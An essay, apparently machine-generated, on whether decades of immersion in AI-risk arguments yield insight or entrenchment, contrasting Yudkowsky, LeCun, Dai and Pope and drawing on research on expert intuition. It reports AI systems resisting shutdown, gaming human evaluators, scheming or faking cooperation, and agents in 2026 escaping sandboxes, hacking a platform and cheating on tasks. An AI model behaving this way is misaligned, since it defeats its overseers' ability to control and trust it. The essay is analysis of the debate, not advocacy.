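# Long Immersion in AI Risk Arguments: Insight or Entrenchment?

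## Two readings of long immersion

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The field is young, but some of its members have thought about little else for ten or twenty years. Several of them say they have learned something about the difficulty of the problem in that time that they cannot fully put into words. Critics say that people who spend that long on one body of arguments, mostly among others who accept it, grow committed to it and lose their sense of how likely it is to be true. Some researchers who have built AI systems for decades and see little danger also appeal to experience, and they face the same charge.

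Two well-known figures with long involvement in AI disagree about whether it will wipe out humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI, and has warned for about twenty years that such AI would end life on Earth. *DoomsdAI*, a syndicated profile in DT Next, reports that when he first met its reporter, he put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. Yann LeCun has over forty years of experience in AI, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), and is best known for his work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

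Both men give reasons for their estimates. LeCun argues that current systems still reason poorly and that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. According to Park (2026), in the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, he added in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule over people. Yudkowsky and his colleagues have written a book arguing the other side. But no list of reasons yields 99.5% or zero by itself. To reach a number, each man must also judge how far to trust a long argument about machines that nobody has built, and how well past engineering predicts future engineering. Neither has managed to set out that judgment in a form the other side has to accept.

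Years of practice do not settle which reading is right either. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did closely related work over a similar period. Forlini notes that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as about 50%.

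### What the dispute is about

This catastrophe is usually called loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it as advanced AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might lose control passively, by handing over one decision after another, or the systems might actively undermine the measures meant to contain them. Definitions vary, which matters when people compare probabilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower bar, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Someone could think loss of control in this sense is likely and still consider extinction a remote possibility.

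Yudkowsky's camp is worried about human extinction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's case. It argues that AI progress won't stop at human ability, and that an AI far better than people in every field (a superintelligence) would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would, it argues, be lethally dangerous. It concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is that everyone dies.

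The field has two quite different ways of studying why AI systems learn the wrong goals, and one is experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward in training. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at finding right answers.

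The other way of working is conceptual, and relies on argument, definition and thought experiment, with little or no testing on actual systems. People used it to arrive at "instrumental convergence", the thesis that advanced AI systems would tend towards the same intermediate goals whatever their final ones. For example, a system achieves nothing once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

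Experiments can give definite results about today's small systems, but those results may not carry over to large systems that don't yet exist. Conceptual arguments address the large systems directly but cannot be tested on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that there was still too little evidence to say whether the capabilities and tendencies of today's systems would grow into loss of control. The Singapore group likewise treated newer experiments, such as those on resistance to shutdown, as evidence about single components of the danger. Anyone who arrives at a figure like 99.5% must therefore rely on argument to fill much of the gap left by present evidence. This makes the effect of long immersion on a person's judgment of arguments important. The effect is also hard to check, because people judging these arguments lack the feedback that eventually corrects an engineer's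 mistaken ideas about bridges.

### Insight and entrenchment

Immersion here means years of sustained work on a body of arguments, usually among others doing the same. A veteran is anyone who has done this, whichever side they take.

The knowledge veterans claim to have gained is often tacit, meaning that it shows in skilled judgment but they cannot fully state it. An experienced mechanic, for example, may hear that an engine is about to fail before she can name the fault. People wouldn't dismiss her for lacking an explanation, but she can open the engine afterwards and check whether she was right.

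Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred different things, roughly seventy of them will come true. Human extinction could happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts, so a veteran's calibration can only be checked on other questions.

Long immersion gives a veteran insight when it makes possible a change in belief that tracks the truth. It entrenches them when it makes them more confident in a belief, or more resistant to evidence, and would have done so whether or not the belief were true. Both can happen to the same person. For example, twenty years of immersion may correctly teach someone that a problem is harder than newcomers think, while also raising their confidence from a justified 60% to an unjustified 99%.

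A true belief can therefore be entrenched. A doctor might conclude from good studies that smoking causes lung cancer, then lecture on the subject for thirty years but stop reading new studies in the tenth year. If no result could now change her mind, her belief is entrenched even though it is true.

### Three routes to a veteran's belief

Evidence and argument may have changed the veteran's mind. The veteran may instead have leaned that way from the start and stayed in the field because it suited that view. Or the view may have hardened over the years because of what the veteran had invested in it and the people around them.

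One person can take all of these routes. Transformer's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky's 2025 book says that he began his career trying to build a general AI, and turned to safety when he realised that such a system could be very hard to control and potentially deadly. He turned against his own project, as one would hope of someone following an argument. Yet he was already captivated by what a superhuman mind could do, so he believed AI would be immensely powerful before he began to worry about it. He also has two decades of public warnings, an institute and a book behind him.

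The investment can be financial. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares, MIRI's president and the book's co-author, has not paid into his retirement savings for ten years. Readers may take this as proof that he means what he says. It also gives him a stake in being right, since each year without saving raises the cost of discovering that he was mistaken.

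LeCun's case has a similar structure. He spent decades building AI systems, saw firsthand what they could not do, and watched colleagues' bold forecasts fail. But a young researcher who feared neural networks would probably not have made a career of them. LeCun is also now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building systems meant to overcome the reasoning limits he sees in today's models, so he has more than an intellectual stake in those limits being deep.

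Observers can easily mistake the influence of prior leanings for the effect of experience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the median attendee put the probability of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in the range of 40 to 60%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) was 5%. The comparison is rough because the wording and answer formats differed, and AI advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. But self-selection probably explains part of the gap. If these attendees went on to spend ten years in the field, someone who met them then might well attribute their worry to that experience, even though many were already worried before the event.

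A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether long immersion produces insight or entrenchment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or professional experience in AI. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off and another that saw it as an agent that may escape control. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of the whole sample, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard of it but knew no more.

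Learning the arguments may make people worry, worried people may seek out the arguments, or a shared circle of colleagues may supply both the vocabulary and the worry. Field's data are consistent with all three explanations. His sample also weakens the evidence, since only one in ten of the people he wrote to replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship. The safety researchers knew machine learning concepts slightly less well than the other respondents did, so each side can complain that the other has spent years on the wrong subject.

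### Why a social cause does not refute a belief

Participants in this dispute are quick to explain one another's views by motive or temperament. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI, and he spoke of its adherents' "paranoia". He also tells the public to ignore the chiefs of AI companies, who have an interest in making their products sound powerful. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) collects further examples. The investor Marc Andreessen sorts pessimists into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists. Hinton attributes the whole split to disposition and mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

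Some of this may be accurate, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them so and everyone around them agreed. The belief has an entirely social cause, but it is still a good one to have because it traces back to astronomers' observations, and teachers would say something else if those observations had come out differently. What matters is whether the social process responds to the facts at any point.

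Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9, and that long immersion convinces 80% of people if the danger is real and 40% if it is not. Meeting a convinced veteran should then double the outsider's odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%, which is still far below the veteran's own estimate. If immersion instead convinces 80% of people whether or not the danger is real, the odds stay at 1 to 9. With entrenchment this complete, the veteran's conviction gives the outsider no reason to think the danger either more or less likely.

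Departures have a similar effect. If everyone who remains unconvinced leaves the field, the veterans who are left will agree with each other whether the danger is real or not, and their agreement is uninformative. (How many of them are left might still tell an outsider something.)

### What each reading predicts

No one can observe a veteran's thinking directly, so the readings have to be distinguished by what each predicts. The table also includes the possibility that the veteran already held the belief and immersion had no effect.

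| | Insight | Entrenchment | Prior leaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour under surprise | Says in advance what would count against the view; revises when it happens | Fits any event into the view afterwards | Reacts much as they would have in their first year |
| Forecasting accuracy | Better than newcomers on related questions that time can settle | No better than newcomers, but more confident | Same as newcomers of similar outlook |
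| Reversals | Some, even late, in the direction of the evidence | Rare, and rarer as public commitment grows | Few among those who stay, because doubters left early |
| Grasp of rival views | Can state them to their holders' satisfaction | Caricature, which may worsen with time | Thin from the beginning |

None of these signs, including surprise, is conclusive. Both camps kept their views after the events of summer 2026. That July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the "sandboxes" meant to isolate them were leaky and badly designed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the same summer as one in which agents broke loose and coordinated in swarms to cheat on tasks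 and acquire resources.

This is not necessarily bad for either, although it looks that way. Someone who already expected poorly contained agents to escape has no reason to change their mind when they do. Kraus (2025) observes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that AI changed a great deal after 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism held steady. That steadiness is suspicious only if the changes should have altered his view. The company Mechanize goes further and calls the case for doom unfalsifiable, in a text reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Mechanize is hardly neutral, since its critics say that its own work will destroy the world. Still, its complaint suggests the right remedy, which is to commit beforehand to what evidence would count against one's view.

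Some people within the community have attempted this. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the conceptual debate takes place, Valentine (2025) proposed that the forum's members seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025. He compared the proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share once it falls to a set price. His condition is vague, and he admitted that he did not know how to define "basically like it does today".

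Forecasting gives firmer results because other people can score the predictions. But a veteran may understand why a superintelligence would be hard to control without being especially good at predicting next year's benchmark results, and a good record on such short-term predictions is only limited evidence of how well someone can forecast the end of the century.

Reversals are an ambiguous test of entrenchment. Veterans who never change their minds may be entrenched, or they may have been right early and seen nothing since to change their view. A reversal can also have social causes, such as a new employer or new friends, so it matters whether the new evidence or the social change came first.

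The ideological Turing test directly measures how well people understand rival views. A person writes a defence of a position they reject, and judges try to tell it from one written by someone who holds that position. Field's survey used a much weaker measure, asking only how familiar people were with certain terms. Passing the test would not rule out entrenchment, because a practised debater can recite the other side's case for years without considering it. Failing is more informative, because someone who cannot state the rival view has probably not weighed it.

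## What veterans say they have learned and cannot easily pass on

Yudkowsky has made the boldest claim to knowledge that is hard to pass on. Kraus recounts that on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment. Later that year he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points on why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the broad abilities of a human mind) to kill everyone. Most of the points are about machines, but a few near the end are about the people who study them and why he thinks so few people see what he does.

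### A list that nobody else had written

In item 39 Yudkowsky says that he worked out the difficulties without prompting, and that he has little hope of good alignment work from people who waited for someone else to persuade them. He calls the ability to notice such difficulties unaided an "opaque piece of cognitive machinery" that he does not know how to train into others. He guesses that it is related to "security mindset", the habit among computer security specialists of assuming that a system will break and looking for how. In item 41 he adds that reading the list cannot make someone a core alignment researcher. He would consider someone a peer if they could have written it from scratch, and he says that no one had done so in the twenty-one years since he began.

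In item 40, Yudkowsky applies this to accomplished people from other fields. Many of them made their names in areas where results quickly show whether an idea was good, and they may do less well without that feedback. He writes that they cannot tell good alignment work from bad, and that funders can't either unless he supervises them closely. He concedes that talented young people who have done the reading have better odds than a random person, and that some of his own analysis is certainly mistaken, though correcting it wouldn't necessarily make the outlook more hopeful. But if only people who can judge alignment work can recognise that ability, nobody else can check whether Yudkowsky has it.

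In item 37, he gives advice that even a newcomer could follow. In most fields, he writes, bright young people ignore the warnings of "cynical old veterans", fail, and become cynical veterans themselves. Nobody can learn this way if the first serious failure kills everyone, so he argues that newcomers should adopt the veteran's outlook before they fail.

This advice rests on a rule of probability. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is an 80% chance that after ten years of work she will give alignment a 10% chance of success, and a 20% chance that she will give it 60%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. If she says 50%, she is ignoring something she already expects to learn.

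The rule works only if evidence would change her mind over the ten years. If she expects to become pessimistic just because all her colleagues are, she has no reason to become pessimistic now. Item 37 therefore depends on the assumption that a veteran's pessimism is insight, which is the point in dispute.

Yudkowsky had described the difficulty of passing on what he knows in more detail the year before, in a long written conversation with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, about how AI would develop. Ngo wanted to understand Yudkowsky's reliance on expected utility theory. In this theory, for each available action, an agent multiplies how much it wants each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky expects powerful AI systems to behave roughly like this. He told Ngo that to understand the concept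 as he did, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe".

He then prescribed one anyway, which was to find agents whose choices violate the theory and work out how to drain them of money, a few dozen times over. For example, suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each swap to something he likes better. If he starts with juice, he pays a cent for coffee, another for tea and a third for juice, and ends up with his original drink and three cents less. After enough of these exercises, a student may begin to see the pattern in behaviour that nobody has described in those terms. People learn a good deal of mathematics in the same way. Yudkowsky thought most people in his circle had never used a generalisation that reaches so far past the obvious cases. He said that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge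 to them "feels doomed".

Ngo asked for successful predictions that people had made with the theory, which an outsider could check. Yudkowsky answered that common sense already covers most of what the theory predicts, such as that people want some things more than others, or that someone stopped by a regulation from making money one way will look for another. Ngo replied that people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that predictions made in advance are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said that there were only two major examples of general optimisers, natural selection and human beings, and that everyone had already seen how both turned out. Ngo thought that having so few examples made the lack of predictions more worrying.

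Ngo's request was reasonable even if the homework works exactly as Yudkowsky says. A student who completes it will understand expected utility very well but still won't know whether the AI systems that companies build will behave as the theory describes. Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the danger depended heavily on that question.

### Rejecting a design unread

Some veterans say they can tell that an alignment plan fails without working through it. Physicists do the same with perpetual motion machines, which are supposed to run forever or produce energy from nothing. Anorlunda explains to users of a physics forum in *Why We Don't Discuss Perpetual Motion Machines (PMM)* that any such machine would violate the conservation of energy, the second law of thermodynamics, or both. The flaw in a given design may be very hard or even impossible to find, but the machine still will not work.

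An old design for a perpetual motion wheel shows why. An inventor hangs weights on hinged arms around a wheel, so that the arms swing outward on one side and that side always looks heavier. A weight of mass *m* that falls through a height *h* releases energy *mgh*, where *g* is the strength of gravity, and lifting it back takes the same amount. After a full turn every weight is back where it began, so gravity has supplied no net energy and friction has taken some away. This result doesn't depend on the shape or number of the arms, so a physicist can reject every wheel of this type without knowing which joint the inventor misjudged.

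Yudkowsky commented in 2025 on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a proposal for handing alignment research over to AI systems. He wrote that when he sees a long, complicated plan that does not state its key problem and solution up front, he guesses that its author is like an inventor whose machine has grown too complicated for him to track how the conservation laws apply.

His equivalent of a conservation law was a principle about training. Developers can often train an AI to solve problems whose solutions they can check. But if people cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, an AI trained on their verdicts will learn to exploit their errors. He imagined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, holding essay contests on what it was getting wrong, with judges who always gave the prize to someone who thought AI risk was even smaller than the funder did.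 An AI trained on those prizes would learn to be reassuring. Anyone who plans to train an AI on human verdicts about alignment has to explain where better judgment will come from.

The proposal's author answered with an example in which an AI might imitate Yudkowsky working for three months, then build an imitation of him working for six months, then twelve, and so on up to decades. Each step would be small enough for the previous imitation to check. Other commenters doubted that many short stretches of work add up to one long one. The author agreed that his scheme was probably far from the best, and said that the main task for humans was to keep the first imitation from scheming, or faking cooperation while pursuing its own goals. He regarded this as a messy empirical question. Yudkowsky's challenge did not depend on the plan's details, and within a few replies it had brought out the assumption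 that the rest of the plan depended on, though it did not show that the assumption was false.

A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine outright because people have tested the laws of thermodynamics in countless situations. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who thinks doom unlikely, called it "completely ridiculous" to equate speculation about how AI systems will develop with evidence of that strength. Yudkowsky has conceded much of the point. He told Ngo that if alignment were a matter of thermodynamics, they would not be having a debate, because he would simply say that the thing could not be built. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, he says that nothing on the list is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, whereas no textbook would help anyone build a perpetual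 motion machine. The comparison therefore justifies asking an author to name the trick that makes a plan work, but not rejecting the plan if the author has an answer.

It can also make a veteran dismiss good news. A physicist shown an engine that seems to beat the theoretical limit on efficiency will look for a hidden source of power, and will be right to. A veteran who treats every promising alignment result the same way, based on a much less tested principle, has stopped learning from results.

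Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, uses the same comparison against superintelligence itself. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), he imagines the carmakers of a century ago investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel, and wonders whether the billions Mark Zuckerberg is spending on superintelligence are the modern equivalent. If Lawrence is right, the machine Yudkowsky fears will never exist. Both men have spent decades thinking about intelligent machines, and each has come to sense that someone else's project conflicts with something like a law of nature. An outsider who trusts one man's sense of this needs a reason not to trust the other's.

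### What the builders say they know

People who worry about AI do not generally accuse LeCun of misunderstanding the systems he has spent decades building. In the discussion under *AGI Ruin*, a MIRI staff member said a colleague had talked with LeCun and been impressed by how clearly he thought about AI. This made it more surprising that the conversations about risk had gone badly. Another commenter counted LeCun among the would-be AGI builders who had believed foolish things about the danger for decades, despite hearing good counter-arguments.

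Other optimists appeal to what they have studied. Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), grants that Yudkowsky is the better writer and says that his own effort has gone almost entirely into neuroscience, deep learning and programming graphics chips. He writes that he has more of the technical knowledge needed to judge the case for doom in detail than most people do, and he finds the case badly overconfident. He also argues that rival accounts of AI, including his own, have made better predictions. Readers without his background can look up those predictions, but his remark about his knowledge gives them little help in judging the case.

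People in this dispute also count different things as experience. The publisher of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book describes them as two of the field's earliest researchers, with decades of study behind them. In a LessWrong review, a semi-outsider points out that neither man is a machine learning researcher or takes part in the experimental work of training and debugging today's systems. Both descriptions are accurate, but they don't settle whether the danger depends more on what any very capable mind would do or on how engineers happen to train a particular one.

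In 2023 Pope described himself as an alignment insider who put the chance of doom at around 5%, and he went through a podcast interview with Yudkowsky claim by claim. His reasons come mostly from how training works. He argues that when researchers find a better way to make AI systems capable, existing alignment methods usually still work on the result with some ordinary engineering. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards responses that people rate highly. He also rejects the argument that training will fail to give AI the intended goals because evolution failed to make humans care about spreading their genes. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for valuing it, but a language model learns about human values from its training data, and its developers can reward it for acting on them.

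Pope found it patronising to hear that optimists had not met the real difficulties yet, though he admitted that the claim could still be true. He replied that veterans had been wrong about machine learning before. Experts in statistical learning theory had respectable reasons to think that very large neural networks would memorise their training examples and fail on anything new, but they were mistaken. Yudkowsky himself had once dismissed the idea that intelligence would emerge from a network just because it resembled the brain.

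Pope's most pointed example concerns generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Yudkowsky had argued that a complicated alignment scheme would not work on the first try, and assumed that these networks had not either. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked within a day. Pope argues that it should be easier to learn to judge the difficulty of machine learning research than of alignment research, because there are so many more finished projects to learn from, yet Yudkowsky misjudged a machine learning project. A single mistake proves little, but this is the right kind of check because it compares a veteran's sense of difficulty with something that has already happened.

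The exchange also shows how badly two well-informed people can misunderstand each other. On the podcast, Yudkowsky spoke of future systems that get smarter as they run. Pope, who had read much of his writing, thought he meant training and replied that current models already do this. Yudkowsky cleared up the confusion in one sentence, saying he had meant improvement while a finished model is in use, which current models do not show from one conversation to the next. Pope corrected his post but still disagreed, because he thought developers could already build models that learn continuously and mostly chose not to. Some of the difficulty veterans have in conveying what they know may come from ordinary ambiguity between people who have used different vocabularies for years.

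### Four things a veteran might have

When veterans say that years of work have taught them how hard alignment is, they may mean different things, some of which are much easier to write down than others.

A veteran may have become good at spotting flaws. He can put each flaw he finds into a sentence, as Yudkowsky did with his question about the source of better judgment. The ability to find the next one is harder to write down, just as a book of annotated chess games does not make its reader a master. Outsiders could still test this ability by giving veterans and newcomers plans with known flaws and counting how many each group finds. Such a test is hard to build for alignment. Pope observes that people who break into computer systems earn their reputation as experts because everyone can see when a system is broken. No one can similarly show that a plan for aligning a superintelligence would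 break, and intuition tends to be reliable only where practice brings clear feedback.

Veterans could write down almost all of their **memory of failed attempts**. One commenter on the proposal to imitate Yudkowsky objected that Ought, a research organisation, had run roughly that experiment years before and that it had not worked at all, which readers can check. But an accurate memory can still mislead when conditions change. Yudkowsky told Ngo that in his arguments with the economist Robin Hanson around 2008 he had overlooked the dull possibility that people would make rapid progress by applying enormous computing power to a problem. Few people talked that way then, because their experience gave them little reason to. LeCun's memory of missed deadlines for human-level AI has the same weakness, since the next forecast could be right even after a long run of premature ones.

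**Taste** is a sense of which questions deserve years of work. In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi complained on LessWrong that Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all work on making present-day neural networks safe, although the research MIRI chose to do had at best an indirect bearing on the problem. He later apologised for his tone but said the underlying issues still mattered to him. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by comparing such work to building a bridge to the moon. Metallurgists could make stronger and stronger metals, and the bridge would get taller, but no metal would ever be strong enough because the moon moves relative to the Earth. The example is convincing because every reader knows that the moon moves, but people disagree about whether there is any comparable fact in alignment. A veteran can write down which projects he would fund and some of his reasons, and others can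 see years later which projects paid off, but he may not be able to give them his confidence that a line of work is hopeless.

The rest is a felt sense of difficulty, and a veteran can put very little of it into words. He can give a probability without conveying his reasons for it, and he may not have a settled probability at all. When Ngo asked how likely it was that some unforeseen development would save humanity, Yudkowsky said that he did not find probabilities especially helpful there, then allowed that it was less than 10%. In the same conversation he said that he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. In November he called this incautious and suggested that "would not be the least bit surprised" might be better. That is a much weaker claim, and a listener who took the original as a report from a trained instinct would have badly overestimated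 how strong the instinct was.

### Could anyone else have written the list?

The replies to *AGI Ruin* offer a rough test of Yudkowsky's claim that only he could have written it. Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, quoted earlier writing by other people that covered several of the points, then offered five more difficulties off the top of his head. One was that nobody can establish that a finished model is safe without knowing how its developers trained it, however good their inspection tools, because the model might hide its deception the way a cipher hides a message. Another drew on Rice's theorem from computer science, which says that no general procedure can decide interesting questions about what programs do. Yudkowsky encouraged him to turn these into a post and keep going. He added that he had been trying to list more central difficulties.

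Hubinger could clearly make a quick start on naming difficulties that were not on the list. The two men had no shared way to settle whether these were less central than the ones on it, which is a matter of taste.

Other readers questioned what the earlier silence proved. One suggested several researchers, including Soares and Paul Christiano, could have written the list but thought they had better things to do. Another said they had learned little new from the list. Alex Turner, who came to reject much of this way of thinking, replied that reading it had made him more optimistic because it showed him how vague many of the classic arguments were.

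A more sympathetic reader thought Yudkowsky's real complaint was that no one else was discovering new difficulties without a prompt from him. Hardly anyone in the field could meet that standard, since most learned the subject partly from his writing. The same reader doubted that Yudkowsky had met it himself, because his essays about his early years do not quite fit the claim that he started from nothing. The general worry is older than he is. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

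The most awkward reply for Yudkowsky came from Wei Dai, who had been worried for about as long. Dai pointed to a message he had posted in 2004 on SL4, a mailing list, arguing that Yudkowsky's institute should not try to build a safe AI. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his SL4 messages from 2002 to 2008. Dai wrote that until recently he had been consistently more pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and that he had made a somewhat similar list of his own. He had been arguing with the institute all along, so he did not reach his views in isolation, but he comes closer than anyone else in the thread to the peer that item 41 describes.

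Dai nevertheless put the chance of a good outcome closer to 20% than to 1%, ranging from 10 to 30% depending on his mood. His main hope was that developers could train a powerful system just by having it imitate what people write, then use it to speed up safety research. *AGI Ruin* holds that this is probably impossible, because words reveal only the surface of human thought. Dai pointed out that children learn to think from the words and behaviour of others, perhaps through a general method of imitation that machines could match. He did not know how to rule this out with much confidence, and asked Yudkowsky to explain how, if he knew.

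A 20% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 4, and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, which are about twenty-five times worse. Dai and Yudkowsky had both thought about the problem for about two decades and largely agreed on what could go wrong. If immersion had given both men an accurate sense of the overall difficulty, their estimates should have been much closer.

Dai has since become gloomier. In a later comment he wrote that reality had turned out near the most pessimistic end of what he had expected, and he was puzzled that philosophers were still publishing estimates of around 10% for the risk. Six years earlier he had listed the philosophical problems he thought AI safety would have to solve, and he had hoped that many philosophers would take them up, with time and money to work on them, as advanced AI came closer. He was disappointed to see nearly the opposite happening.

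## When practice produces trustworthy intuition

Yudkowsky and Dai disagree widely despite long experience, so an outsider needs some other way to tell whose judgment to trust. Psychologists have long studied when an experienced person's hunches deserve trust, mostly in people whose judgments could later be checked against what happened. The best-known answer comes from Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly intuition can mislead people, including professionals, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying professionals with superb intuitions. They expected to disagree, but after several years of work they found that they mostly agreed.

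### How experience becomes intuition

In the 1980s Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies made decisions under time pressure. A commander usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had guessed that he would compare two. He recognised the kind of fire he was facing, an action came to mind, and he imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If he found a problem, he altered the plan, and he moved on to another only if he could not fix the problem.

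A person builds this ability one case at a time. She notices something about a situation, makes a judgment and soon sees the outcome. If she was wrong, she gives that cue less weight next time. After enough cases, the cue brings the answer to mind without deliberate reasoning. Herbert Simon wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". He and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Strong players take about ten years to learn that many.

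People can use a cue without being able to name it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but who could not at first explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them in detail about particular cases and identified a set of warning signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the reverse of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became a training course. Interviewers could question alignment veterans in the same way and would probably learn something, but they would have no equivalent of the blood test to check the answers against.

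The chess research also bears on Yudkowsky's claim to see what others miss. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov spotted patterns that other grandmasters could not find, but those grandmasters could see that the patterns were sound once someone led them through the reasoning. Someone with a rare intuition can therefore persuade competent colleagues after the fact. Yudkowsky sometimes does this with a flaw in a particular plan, but he has not done it with his overall estimate of AI risk.

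### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which observable cues reliably predict what happens next. People also need long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback to learn those regularities.

Firefighting is a fairly regular environment, because a burning building very likely shows signs of weakness before it collapses. The stock market is not, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted a company's share price, and the price would have moved. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets win more often, and someone who pays attention gets better at finding them.

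Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. They ask readers to imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, and no analyst, however experienced, could have predicted how.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that experts' competence depends on the task more than psychologists had assumed. Researchers who studied clinical psychologists had found experts unimpressive, and those who studied physicists had found them excellent. Shanteau thought both groups were right about the people they had studied. He found that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts performed well. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence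 analysts performed poorly. The successful professions tended to judge things that stay the same during examination, repeat similar tasks and get feedback. The others more often had to predict what people would do.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices very well and still be poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in most professions. They add that neither the professional nor an observer can easily tell where the skill stops.

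Judging whether a superintelligence would stay under control looks much more like the work on Shanteau's second list. The judgment concerns an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns, the decisive case has not happened yet, and the experts disagree. An outsider therefore has little reason to defer to a veteran's hunch about control merely because the veteran has held it for twenty years, though the hunch may still be right.

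### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate enough to correct a mistaken intuition, and wicked ones, where feedback misleads. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then went on to the next patient without washing his hands. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease, and each success would have made him more confident in his intuition.

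Something similar could happen to either camp in the AI dispute. Suppose a respected pessimist says that a line of research is hopeless. Students and funders go elsewhere, so the research produces nothing, which seems to confirm the prediction. Or suppose an engineer trains a model on examples that closely resemble a safety test. The model passes, whether or not it would behave well in other situations. The second case is easier to check, because the engineer can run a different test.

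### What conceptual researchers have had to learn from

Most of the feedback on conceptual alignment work has come from colleagues. Someone publishes a plan and others look for the flaw, often within days. Soares, for instance, reviewed a series of current research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting one "hard bit" of the problem. He expects an AI's abilities to start carrying over to new situations much better than its alignment does at some point, and expects this to break many safeguards that had worked until then.

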